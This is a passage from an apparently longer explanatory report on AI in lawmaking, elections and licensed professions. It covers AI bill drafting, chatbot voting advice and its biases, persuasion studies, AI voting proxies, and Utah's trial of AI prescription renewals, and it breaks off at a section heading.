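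By 2026, drafting bills with AI was ordinary enough that few people announced it. The Next Web reports that four congressional aides told Politico the practice was becoming routine in the House. An aide quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) uses Microsoft's Copilot to write amendments to spending bills. The Republican Study Committee, a group of House conservatives, built a "Byrd Bot" to generate provisions that fit the Senate's rules for passing budget bills by simple majority. It used the tool for a plan with $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026). In the states, South Dakota Searchlight (2026) found that chatbots were used to help draft and refine bills in that year's session.

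Companies have begun to sell tools specialised for drafting laws. FiscalNote's PolicyNote helps draft bills and predicts whether they will pass. Those predictions would also help a drafter judge how much a legislature will accept. Vulcan Technologies sells a system that proposes statutory or regulatory text with citations, and Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* reports that the company already has clients in state and federal government.

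Even so, Politico found no bill written entirely by AI that had been put to a vote in either chamber of Congress. This is weak evidence that no such bill exists, since, according to one aide, people who use AI tend not to talk about it. The finding does suggest that committees and the House's lawyers still rework most of what they receive.

Lawyers in the Office of the Legislative Counsel spend longer fixing AI drafts than they would need to write the bills themselves, according to somebody who has advised the office. They find incorrect references to existing statutes, and definitions of "state" that leave out Washington, DC, and tribal nations. Wade Ballou, who ran the office until 2024, said that AI also struggles to tell whether a sum should be a tax credit, a deduction or a grant.

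Better models should make fewer false references, but choosing between a tax credit and a deduction is a policy decision. A $1,000 deduction saves $370 for someone who pays the top federal rate of 37% and $120 for someone who pays 12%. A $1,000 credit can save each of them $1,000. An experienced lawyer asks the member which she wants, but if a chatbot picks one without telling her, it determines who benefits, and she may never notice that there was a choice.

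The office's workload has grown less than the first reports suggested. Requests rose 72% in the first 60 days of the Congress that began in 2025, compared with the same period two years earlier, but over 13 months the rise was only 5.7%. Burke told Congress in March 2026 that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload". Any increase would fall on a less experienced staff, since 58% of the office's lawyers have under ten years' service. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes the AI drafts as the latest stage of a much longer decline in Congress's capacity. In 1995, for example, the House cut its committee staff by about a third and Congress closed the office that advised it on technology.

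Government agencies have gone further than legislatures. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that officials had used an AI tool at the US housing department to make decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks, in an effort to find rules to abolish. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used it on an unpublished aviation rule. The department's general counsel told staff that it wanted regulations that were "good enough."

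An American agency must usually publish a proposed rule, take comments from the public and answer the significant ones. A court can strike the rule down if the agency's reasoning is poor. Airlines and safety groups employ people to read aviation rules, so informed opponents would read a rule drafted by AI. They would be less likely to catch every error if the agency issued rules several times faster.

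In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates' cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to track the effects of laws and suggest amendments. The cabinet predicted that this would cut the time needed to make a law by up to 70%. No rival party or independent committee can block an AI proposal that the government supports. The Federal National Council, the country's nearest equivalent to a parliament, is mainly advisory, and the emirates' rulers appoint half its 40 members.

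### The South Korean president and Gemini

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, wanted the heads of two new bodies, the Serious Crimes Investigation Agency and the Prosecution Service, to attend cabinet meetings. The opposition objected that these agencies might have to investigate members of the government, and the heads of such bodies had customarily stayed away. On October 21, 2026, Lee posted an answer from Gemini under the heading "I asked Gemini". According to *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026), the answer stated that the objection contradicted the law placing both agencies under the president's authority.

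Lee's opponents then consulted Gemini too. Kim Jae-won, a senior member of the main opposition party, asked whether attendance could undermine confidence in the investigators' neutrality and received a warning that it could. Yoon Sang-hyun cited to a parliamentary audit a Gemini answer that regular attendance was inappropriate. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng, the newspaper Chosun Ilbo also asked, and the answer was that the heads of such agencies do not in principle attend. Lee Jun-seok, a lawmaker from a smaller party, asked why the country should not "just replace the president with Gemini".

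The chatbot almost certainly did not make the decision. The president's office said that Lee had already defended the policy at a cabinet meeting on October 13 and had used Gemini only to check facts about the law, the newspaper Segye Ilbo reported. Lee said he had cited it to show that the criticism contradicted basic logic. Critics made a stronger objection, also reported by Segye Ilbo, that he was offering a private company's AI in place of an official legal opinion. An official opinion has a named author whom parliament can question about it.

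Much of the disagreement between the answers came from the questions. Lee asked about the president's legal powers, while Kim asked about public confidence, which a lawful arrangement can still damage. Na Kyung-won, another opposition member, accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (Han, 2026) cites an analysis in which the researchers Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler note that the same question can also produce different answers on different occasions.

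### How an AI drafter differs from a lobbyist

A legislator who knows who a lobbyist's client is can allow for what the client wants. Murt said that for some legislators a mention of the Koch brothers, wealthy backers of conservative causes, would have been "a show-stopper". The memos he signed did not mention them, however, and Sonnenberg says he did not know his expert worked for the Chamber of Commerce. AI drafts are therefore replacing a system in which the author was often hidden too.

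The client's opponents are harder to replace because they have a reason to read the bill and look for the clause that its author hoped nobody would notice. The Korean dispute suggests that one AI system can supply arguments to both sides of an open disagreement. It would be less help with a point that neither side had thought to raise, such as whether "state" includes Washington, DC.

Suppose a sponsor's aide, an opponent's aide, a committee researcher and a drafting lawyer each have an even chance of spotting a flaw in a bill. If they work independently, all four will miss it about 6% of the time. If they all rely on one AI system with the same even chance, they may all miss it half the time. One lawmaker told The Economist (2026) that he sometimes runs a prompt "ten times or a hundred times over" to find the right answer, which would expose random errors but not one the system makes every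 time.

Hearings could weaken in the same way. The Inquirer's aide said his subcommittee had used AI to suggest witnesses and help write lawmakers' questions for them. If the same system also drafted the bill, it would have influenced both the text and the choice of people to criticise it. The House's drafting lawyers are an accidental exception, because they are not allowed to use commercial AI tools on members' bills. Charlotte Lee, who helped design the office's own software for comparing bills with existing law, called this ban "a complete incongruency". But the ban also means that one set of reviewers doesn't share the drafters' blind spots. The office is now evaluating Copilot for tasks such as legal research.

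AI can also do research for legislators who lack staff. Monique Priestley, a Democrat in Vermont's House of Representatives, told The Economist that she checks lobbyists' claims with AI during hearings and has "actually caught lobbyists in lies". If a shortage of research drives copying, as Hertel-Fernandez argues, members who can do their own research with AI should copy less. Any decline will be hard to measure, because a lobby group can now have AI reword its model bill for each of the fifty states, and the software behind *Copy, Paste, Legislate* would not detect the reworded versions.

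### Krell's proposed amendment

Maggy Krell, a Democrat in the California Assembly, planned to introduce a state constitutional amendment on December 7, 2026, that would forbid AI to replace human decision-making in lawmaking. Legislators could still use AI to research, compare and summarise laws. A law made in violation of this ban would be invalid. Krell told NPR that "AI is not the 4th branch of government", but did not explain how anyone would determine whether AI had replaced human decision-making. The amendment would need a two-thirds vote in both houses and then voter approval.

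Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR that a law against using AI needs to be precise "about what it is that can't be used by whom". Suppose, for example, that a member has a chatbot write a housing bill and introduces it unread. Lawyers correct it and two committees amend it. The bill needs 41 votes to pass the Assembly and gets 45, ten of them from members who voted as a chatbot advised. The sponsor made no real decision about the text, but the committees did, and the bill would have failed without the ten members' votes. If those members had followed their party's instructions instead, nobody would call the law invalid.

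A court would also struggle to get evidence. California judges generally accept the official text of a statute as proof that the legislature passed it properly, and in 1975 the state's supreme court refused to let litigants question county supervisors about their reasons for adopting an ordinance. Courts would therefore have to rely on voluntary disclosure. A legislator who admitted to using ChatGPT, as Kolodin did, would be helping anyone who wanted the law struck down, so members would learn to keep quiet. A company facing a fine, however, would have good reason to allege that a machine wrote the statute.

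Cary Coglianese, who has argued elsewhere for a right to better decisions rather than human ones, told NPR that legislators who rely on AI too much might "start to abdicate" without thinking problems through, but that AI could also reduce mistakes and human prejudice in lawmaking. He attributes part of the public's unease to an "ick factor". Calo worries that lawmakers will never learn to write laws. Most of them already leave the drafting to others, so the greater loss would be among the staff who know which questions to ask about a draft.

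California already has a lawmaking rule that is much easier to enforce. Since 2016 its constitution has required the legislature to publish a bill in its final form for 72 hours before the last vote, except in an emergency, and a court can check the dates. Krell could propose a similar rule for drafts, such as one requiring sponsors to publish the first version of a bill and name who or what supplied it. Some sponsors would lie or not know the source. But the rule would cover drafts from lobbyists as well as chatbots, and opponents would have those 72 hours to look for what the drafter had put in.

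## Voters, voting advice tools and AI proxies

Voters have even less reason than legislators to research a decision, because a single vote almost never settles an election. In much of Europe, millions of voters use voting advice applications, online tools that compare a voter's answers on issues with the positions of parties or candidates and rank the parties or candidates by closeness of match. A voter with no other opinion of them may adopt the ranking. The tool's makers then have the same kind of influence as anyone else who draws up a list of options.

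### How the tools rank parties

Before a national election, Germany's Wahl-O-Mat presents users with 38 statements. They can agree, disagree, stay neutral or skip each one, and can double the weight of those they care about most. The parties answer the same statements themselves. StemWijzer in the Netherlands works in much the same way. Switzerland's smartvote asks up to 75 questions and also matches voters with individual candidates. More than half of voters used such a tool before recent elections in the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden, and about a fifth did in Germany and Switzerland, according to Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues, in *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?*

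The ranking of parties depends on how the tool compares their answers with the voter's. Suppose a voter agrees with all four statements in a questionnaire. In the table, 1 means agree, 0 neutral and −1 disagree. The distance on a statement is the gap between the voter's number and the party's.

| | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 3 | Statement 4 | Exact matches | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
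| Voter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | | |
| Party A | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| Party B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

A tool that counts exact matches recommends Party A, which has two to Party B's one. A tool that adds up distances recommends Party B, because its total distance from the voter is 3 and Party A's is 4. The Wahl-O-Mat in effect adds up distances, since it gives two points for the same answer, one for a neighbouring answer and none for the opposite answer. Party B would score five points out of eight and Party A four.

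Neither method is wrong. Party A would work for two of the things this voter wants and against the other two, while Party B mostly has no opinion. But adding up distances favors vague answers. A party that answered "neutral" to every statement would never score below 50% on the Wahl-O-Mat, and the parties know this when they fill in their answers. The result also depends on which statements are included. Without statement 4, the parties would tie at a distance of two each.

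In *The design effects of voting advice applications*, Louwerse and Rosema (2014) applied different methods for generating advice to the answers of real StemWijzer users. Most users would have received a different recommendation under another method.

Outsiders can at least check these tools, because the statements, the parties' answers and the formula are usually public. Parties can also challenge the tools in court. In May 2019, days before the European election, a Cologne court ordered the federal agency that publishes the Wahl-O-Mat to take it offline. The court ruled that the tool put small parties at a disadvantage because users could compare only eight parties at a time. The agency settled with Volt, the small party that had sued, and the tool returned before the vote.

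### Whether people follow the advice

Early studies suggested that voting advice tools had large effects. *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications* (Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz, 2021) combined 22 studies with 73,673 participants in nine countries. Users' odds of voting were 1.87 times those of non-users. If 70% of non-users voted, that would mean about 81% of users did. Users' odds of changing their vote choice were 1.44 times those of non-users.

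Most of those studies were observational, and people who choose to look up party positions were probably going to vote anyway. In the randomised experiments alone, the odds ratio for turnout was 1.24, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.90 to 1.72. In the same example, turnout among users would be about 74%, but the confidence interval would run from 68% to 80%. The odds ratio for vote choice fell to 1.04, close to no effect.

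The experiments also had problems. Researchers usually encourage half the participants to use a tool, but many of them ignore the encouragement, and many of the other participants use one anyway. Germann and colleagues cite a Swiss experiment in which 83% of the encouraged group used a tool, but so did 69% of the others. If using the tool had raised turnout by 10 percentage points, turnout in the two groups would have differed by only 1.4 points. Many experiments also measured how often people switched parties, which is a poor measure because good advice persuades some voters to switch and others to stay.

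Germann and colleagues avoided both problems in a trial with more than 3,300 British voters before the 2024 general election. One group had to complete a 25-statement tool to finish the survey and get paid, and nearly all did. The others responded to the same statements without seeing any advice, so the researchers knew what the tool would have recommended. Immediately afterwards, users were 3.7 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for the party the tool ranked first for them. By election day, the difference in actual votes had shrunk to 1.6 points, which could be chance. The difference was 6.7 points among voters who had been undecided, but the tool did not sway decided voters. It also did not raise turnout.

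The effect may be larger outside Britain, since many British voters choose tactically between the two candidates who can win their constituency. When the researchers counted tactical voters by the party they really preferred, the overall effect rose from 1.6 to 3 points.

Frese, Hix and Lachat (2025), in *Quality Not Quantity*, ran the largest encouragement experiment so far, with 6,501 people in Germany, Italy and France during the 2024 European election. They found no effect on turnout, vote switching or political knowledge. They also compared parties that narrowly came first in a user's ranking with parties that narrowly missed. In this non-randomised comparison, coming first raised a party's chance of getting that user's vote by 2 to 6 percentage points. About 18% of people switched parties whether or not they had been invited to use the tool, but users who switched were more likely to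 choose a party they agreed with.

Evidence from other settings supports the same conclusion. *Do Voting Advice Applications Change Political Behavior?* (2021) compares Swiss cantons, where Smartvote was introduced at different times, and finds that turnout did not change but more voters split their ballots between parties. The University of Exeter's *Influence of voting advice web tools is limited during elections* describes a randomised trial of one tool during Istanbul's 2019 local elections. The tool changed which candidates people preferred, mainly among centrists, but the effect faded within two months.

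Most users therefore seem to treat the ranking as one consideration among several. But it can determine how an undecided voter votes, which is fine if the ranking is sound.

### Asking a chatbot instead

General chatbots now do some of the work of voting advice tools, without a fixed questionnaire or a published formula. In the Netherlands, about one citizen in ten was likely to ask AI for election advice in 2025, according to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme. In the United States, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of adults were using chatbots for information about that year's elections. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 people in mid-October. Of these chatbot users, 71% wanted to check something they had heard and 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S.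 adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Those who wanted suggestions make up about 3% of all adults, or roughly eight million people.

One of them, Adam Johnson of West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), he described it as "kind of a people pleaser". ChatGPT declined to tell him how to vote but offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose. Other voters told NPR that chatbots helped with minor races that get little news coverage, where voters would often otherwise guess. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, worried that a chatbot might select facts that suit the voter's existing leanings, leaving people more confident without having learned much.

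Reports on the accuracy of chatbots' election answers conflict. The Korean site Prism Agenda (2026) describes an audit by the American group States United that found no factual errors in answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI. But when auditors asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out the list of candidates 88.9% of the time. The day before the midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were still getting facts about voting wrong and were recommending candidates. The results presumably depend on the products and questions testers choose. Voters are less likely to notice a missing candidate than a wrong date, because nothing in the answer looks false.

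In *AP warns: chatbots give biased voting advice* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four chatbots with the Dutch voting advice tools StemWijzer and Kieskompas shortly before the general election of October 2025. The chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the PVV's share at 30% and the alliance's at 25%. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025), several parties, including the Christian Democrats, almost never came first even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly.

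In the election, the two parties that the chatbots favoured together won about 30% of the vote. D66, a liberal party that the chatbots had barely recommended, came first. The chatbots seem to have sorted voters into left and right and then named the best-known party on each side. Newer models may do better, but voters cannot tell, because the supplier does not publish a formula that anyone could apply to the same answers.

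Even a small effect could matter in a close election. Suppose a tenth of Dutch voters had asked a chatbot how to vote, it had put the PVV first for 30% of them, and 6.7% of that group had switched to the PVV as a result, the same rate at which undecided voters changed their vote in the British trial. The PVV would have gained 0.2% of the vote, and it lost to D66 by about 0.3%. This calculation is rough, and the 6.7% rate is generous because most voters are not undecided.

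Specialised chatbots are not necessarily more reliable. Before Germany's 2025 election, Ina Dormuth and colleagues checked what two AI tools built to inform voters said about parties' positions against the answers the parties had given the Wahl-O-Mat. One tool misstated the positions in 25% of cases and the other in more than half. A tool that looks up the parties' own answers should be able to avoid most such errors.

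### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

None of the chatbots in the Dutch test had instructions to favour a party. Two large studies published in December 2025 measured the effect of chatbots that do. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) assigned more than 2,000 Americans to talk with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. After about six minutes, likely Trump voters who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot had moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the average effect of political advertisements in earlier elections, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about ten points. When Lin and colleagues contacted participants again more than a month later, roughly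 a third of the effect remained.

A shift of 3.9 points on a preference scale does not mean that 3.9% of voters change sides, and most of the people who moved still preferred Trump. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that it was "not a huge effect". But *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies, puts the realistic effect of advertising on vote choices at less than one percentage point, and campaigns still spend billions on it.

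The second study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), was much larger, testing 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British participants. The most persuasive combination of training and instructions moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26 points among people who had initially disagreed. Filling the conversation with factual claims helped most, while tailoring arguments to the individual added little. The methods that made a model more persuasive also made its claims less accurate. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) adds that very small models, which anyone can download, could be trained to be as persuasive as the largest commercial ones.

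In both studies, participants were paid to keep talking. In a real campaign, few people would spend six minutes with a chatbot they knew supported the other side. Rand's later work with Orchinik also suggests a short warning can halve the effect. A voter who asks a chatbot for help with her ballot, however, has already given it her attention and may assume it is neutral.

### Software that votes for you

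Some people want to go beyond advice to AI proxies, which are systems that vote, or choose a vote, on a person's behalf. The physicist César Hidalgo proposed the best-known version in a 2018 talk. Each citizen would have a software delegate that predicted how she would vote on every bill. She would choose what data to train it on, and could have it ask her each time or let it vote automatically. Legislators would no longer need to bundle thousands of issues into one choice every few years.

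The idea depends on how well software can predict a person's votes. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024), which Hidalgo co-wrote, trained six models on Brazilians' preferences about policies from the two main candidates' 2022 programmes. An early version reported that the models correctly predicted 69% to 76% of choices they had not seen. They did better than a rule that assumed each person supported everything their preferred candidate proposed. They were also more accurate for liberal and college-educated participants. If such models voted on people's behalf, they would represent people outside those groups less accurately, without those people knowing it.

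The six models were small even by 2024 standards, and *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) still reports results for the same six. More data about each person helps. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which answered a standard social survey in each person's place. It matched 69% of their answers. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated only 81% of their own answers. Some of a proxy's apparent errors therefore come from people changing their minds or answering carelessly, and data about a voter's past is not enough to distinguish the two.

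Accuracy for individuals is also a poor guide to whether proxies would produce the right result. Suppose 60% of citizens support a bill and every proxy has a 25% chance of getting its owner's vote wrong. Recorded support is then 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 55%, and the bill still passes. Now suppose the proxies record the wrong vote for 30% of supporters but only 10% of opponents. Their accuracy rises from 75% to 78%, but recorded support is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 46%, and the bill fails. Anyone testing such a system would need to check whether its errors favor one side, as well as how many it makes.

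AI proxies will most likely start in online organisations. In a decentralised autonomous organisation, members vote on how to spend shared funds, usually with one vote for each digital token they own. The voting software counts tokens and cannot detect whether a human or a program controls an account, so AI proxies could vote without any change to eligibility rules. Most members never vote, and many hand their votes to a delegate. In 2025 the NEAR Foundation, which supports the NEAR blockchain, said it was developing AI delegates to address low turnout. In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, suggested that members use personal AI models that infer their preferences and consult them only when those preferences are unclear and the question is important.

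Buterin's version saves human attention for the decisions that need it most, but the model selects those decisions. A member would not hear about a decision that her model wrongly classified as trivial. Measuring such delegates by how often they agree with the majority could also overstate how well they work. If 95 of every 100 proposals pass, a delegate that always votes yes will agree with the majority 95% of the time.

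### How funds came to vote automatically

Company shareholders have delegated votes to a form of automatic advice for decades. A large investment fund may own shares in thousands of companies, most of which hold annual meetings in the same few months, with votes on directors, executive pay and other proposals. Proxy advisers, chiefly Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, research these questions and recommend how to vote. Their software can fill in a fund's ballots and submit them unless someone at the fund intervenes.

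Peter Iliev and Michelle Lowry found that more than a quarter of American mutual funds relied almost entirely on ISS between 2006 and 2010. Funds with more to gain from their own research were less likely to follow ISS, as Aghion and Tirole's effort model would predict. The law professor Paul Rose counted 114 institutional investors that voted almost exactly as one of the two advisers recommended in 2020, a practice critics call robovoting.

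Shareholders who vote as an adviser recommends may simply agree with it. Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen separated influence from agreement by using a rule under which ISS examined pay more closely at companies whose returns fell below a threshold. Companies just below and just above it were otherwise much alike. A negative recommendation cut support for a company's executive pay plan by about 25 percentage points.

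David Larcker and colleagues found that many of the companies changed their pay plans before the vote to fit the advisers' published policies, and that share prices tended to fall slightly when they did. Candidates would have the same incentive if millions of voters followed one AI model. They would learn which policies lead the model to recommend a candidate and write their programmes to match, whether or not voters benefited.

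In January 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that JPMorgan's asset management arm would replace proxy advisers with an in-house AI system for American companies. The system would analyse more than 3,000 annual meetings and make recommendations to portfolio managers, who keep the final say. One advantage over robovoting is that funds that each build their own system may make different mistakes.

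Company law lets a shareholder appoint a proxy and give standing instructions, because a share's vote protects an investment that the owner can sell. American regulators require fund managers to vote in their clients' interest and to look into an adviser's competence, but they do not require a person to consider each ballot.

### Personal voting and the secret ballot

Public elections have much stricter rules. Germany's election law says that voters may vote only once and only personally, and that nobody may vote as their representative. Britain and the Netherlands allow proxies, but the proxy must be another voter and may act for only a few people. In most democracies, voters also cannot sell or transfer their votes. An AI system therefore cannot lawfully cast a ballot in such elections, whereas in Fenwick Island an agent can vote for a company that owns a house there.

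Victoria and South Australia adopted the secret ballot in 1856, and Britain followed in 1872, largely to stop landlords and employers from punishing tenants and workers for their votes. Because nobody could see how a man voted, anyone who bribed or threatened him couldn't be sure he had complied. The same secrecy protects a voter whose employer or family tells her to vote as a particular chatbot advises, because she can agree and then vote as she likes.

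Ballot secrecy prevents officials from finding out that a voter copied her choices from a phone. Rules on personal voting cover who marks the ballot, so she complies by marking it herself. Banning phones from the booth would do little to stop this, since she could bring the names on paper.

German law comes closest to regulating the choice itself. A voter who cannot read or has a disability may receive only technical help in expressing a decision that she has made and stated herself. The law forbids help that replaces or changes her own decision-making. If that standard applied to everyone, it would cover a chatbot that picks a voter's candidate and a husband who tells his wife how to vote. No state could enforce it against either without questioning people about their reasons. The rule is workable for assisted voters because a helper is physically present and others may see what he does.

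Online voting weakens even the rule about who casts the ballot. About half of voters in Estonia's 2023 parliamentary election voted over the internet, identifying themselves with an electronic identity and PIN codes. An AI agent with access to the computer and the codes could probably cast the vote, and officials would have trouble telling the agent from its owner. Estonia lets people replace an online vote with a later one, which protects coerced voters but doesn't stop people from willingly letting an agent vote for them.

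### What a voter gives up by delegating

The case for AI proxies starts from how people vote now. In November 2024, Californians had ten statewide measures on their ballots as well as candidate races. Few voters can have studied them all. Many follow a party, a union, a newspaper or a well-informed friend, and others leave the question blank. A parent with two jobs could tell a proxy what she cares about and have it vote on every measure in a way that at least roughly reflects her priorities. People generally accept voters following a union's list, even though the union knows far less about each voter than a proxy would.

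But she chose the union partly because she knows whose interests it represents, and she can leave it for another. An AI proxy's leanings are harder to see, and if most proxies run on a few models, switching proxies may make little difference.

Australians rank candidates in Senate elections, and from 1984 they could delegate that ranking to a party by putting a single "1" next to its name instead of numbering dozens of boxes. The party's registered list then determined the rest of their preferences. By 2013 more than 95% of voters did this. The lists were public, but hardly anyone read them, and small parties traded preferences with each other. That year Ricky Muir of the Australian Motoring Enthusiast Party won a seat in Victoria with 0.5% of first preferences. Most of the people whose votes elected him had probably never heard of him. Parliament abolished the lists in 2016 and now asks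 voters to number at least six parties themselves.

Those voters had all cast personal and secret ballots, but they had only nominal authority over their preferences, while the people who negotiated the lists had effective authority. Parliament could fix this because the lists were official documents and the result was absurd enough to notice. If millions of people privately asked the same AI model to fill in their ballots, there would be no list to abolish, and if the winner were plausible, nobody would have a reason to investigate how the ballots had been filled in.

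A voter can keep her authority more easily than an official with 400 files can, because she has weeks to decide and nobody is timing her. By the counterfactual test, a voter who uses a chatbot to find out what a water board does, and then picks a candidate, has made a real decision. A voter who follows a chatbot's whole list of recommendations, but would refuse to vote for a party she detests, has made a real decision only in the races where she knows enough to object. In the water board race, she would probably vote for whichever candidate it named.

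The public has a larger stake in this than the individual voter does, especially if voting becomes citizens' last means of influencing government, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. If a few AI models in effect chose how people voted, the government would have more reason to court the companies that run those models. Even a perfectly faithful proxy would have a drawback, because citizens who never have to decide how to vote have fewer occasions to notice that their views have changed.

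## Doctors, therapists and other licensed professionals

Doctors have to prove that they are competent because most patients cannot judge a treatment before they have had it. A licence lets its holder use a protected title, such as "registered nurse", and do work that is illegal for anyone else, such as prescribing drugs. In exchange, the holder answers to a licensing board that can suspend or revoke the licence, and a patient harmed by substandard care can sue.

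Most licensing laws assume the holder is human. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a law firm's note for pharmacies, makes this point about the medical and pharmacy acts of most American states.

### What an AI may call itself

Some recent laws restrict only job titles. Since January 1, 2026, Oregon has forbidden a "nonhuman entity" to use nursing titles such as "advanced practice registered nurse". A company that renamed its "AI registered nurse" a "care assistant" would comply even if the software kept giving the same advice. California's AB 489, which took effect the same day, goes further by barring AI products from using terms or phrases that imply a licensed human is providing the care.

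Rules on titles are easy to enforce because a screenshot can prove a breach. The Federal Trade Commission used ordinary consumer protection law in a similar way against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. A 2025 order required the company to pay $193,000 and stop making claims it could not support. The order did not settle whether software may give legal advice.

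### What an AI may do

Under a 2025 Illinois law, only licensed professionals may conduct therapy offered to the public. They may not let AI "make independent therapeutic decisions" or "directly interact with clients in any form of therapeutic communication". AI may draft a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves it. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

The law therefore requires a human to make the final decision on treatment plans and bans chatbots from conducting therapy conversations. A therapist could satisfy the first rule by approving plans without reading them, but a chatbot may not conduct a session even with a therapist's approval. The ban is weakest in how it defines therapy. The law exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, and someone who describes her panic attacks to a general chatbot has not bought a therapy service.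 The therapy app Ash responded to the law by blocking users in Illinois and asking them to write to their legislators, while general chatbots stayed available. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a 2025 Utah law instead requires mental health chatbots to disclose what they are and limits what they may do with personal information.

Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, health insurers' software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another competent licensed professional may make that decision, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history. The law doesn't list approvals among the forbidden acts, so insurers probably have some room to automate them. This asymmetry is sensible because a patient who is wrongly refused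 may go without treatment, whereas a wrong approval costs the insurer money.

The Cigna doctors who signed denials in batches were licensed, so a rule that only required a licensed decision-maker would not have stopped them. SB 1120's requirement to consider the patient's history is more demanding, and a regulator with time records could enforce it, but the law sets no minimum time for a review.

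The ban on unlicensed legal practice is much older. California's version begins "No person shall practice law", and New York has one section for natural persons and another for corporations. Software is neither a natural person nor a corporation, so courts consider whether its seller has practised law. In 2007 a federal appeals court held that the seller of an online bankruptcy program had practised law without a licence in California. The program chose which legal exemptions customers should claim, which went beyond filling in forms.

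In 1999 a federal judge banned the sale in Texas of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for preparing legal documents. Within months the state legislature amended the law to allow such products if they clearly state that they are "not a substitute for the advice of an attorney".

England reserves much less legal work for licensed lawyers, and anyone may give legal advice there. In 2025 its solicitors' regulator authorised Garfield, a law firm whose AI helps clients recover small debts. Named solicitors are answerable for everything the system produces. Utah uses a similar arrangement for prescriptions.

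### Utah's waiver for Doctronic

Utah kept its licensing laws but agreed not to enforce some of them against one company, Doctronic, which has a health chatbot and a telehealth service. In 2024 the legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs a regulatory sandbox where the state waives certain rules for approved trials. The first trial involving prescriptions operates under the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The agreement lets Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs.

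Utah announced the trial in January 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) described Doctronic as the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills. In the same release, the state senator behind the sandbox law praised the principle of "doctor, not device".

A patient who wants a renewal proves her identity and photographs her old label or pill bottle. The system checks a national prescription database for more recent prescriptions, and the patient then answers questions about side effects, allergies, other drugs and changes in her health. The system can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to one of the company's doctors. It is not allowed to prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

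Under the agreement, human review shrinks in stages. For the first 250 patients, doctors check every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they check every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports a 10% sample already in the second stage, which conflicts with the signed terms. The state has since made the first stage harder to leave by requiring each group of drugs to reach 250 prescriptions separately. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) warned that in designs like this human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

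Doctronic initiated contact with Utah. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the state had the "most mature AI sandbox" and that its officials were data-driven, collaborative and friendly to technology. Utah also has a shortage of doctors. The company's proposal cites a report that all but five of the state's counties lack enough primary care physicians in at least part of the county.

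State permission mattered because Doctronic regards its AI as practising medicine, which states regulate. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical technology, and some experts think the program falls under its authority. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

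### The first results

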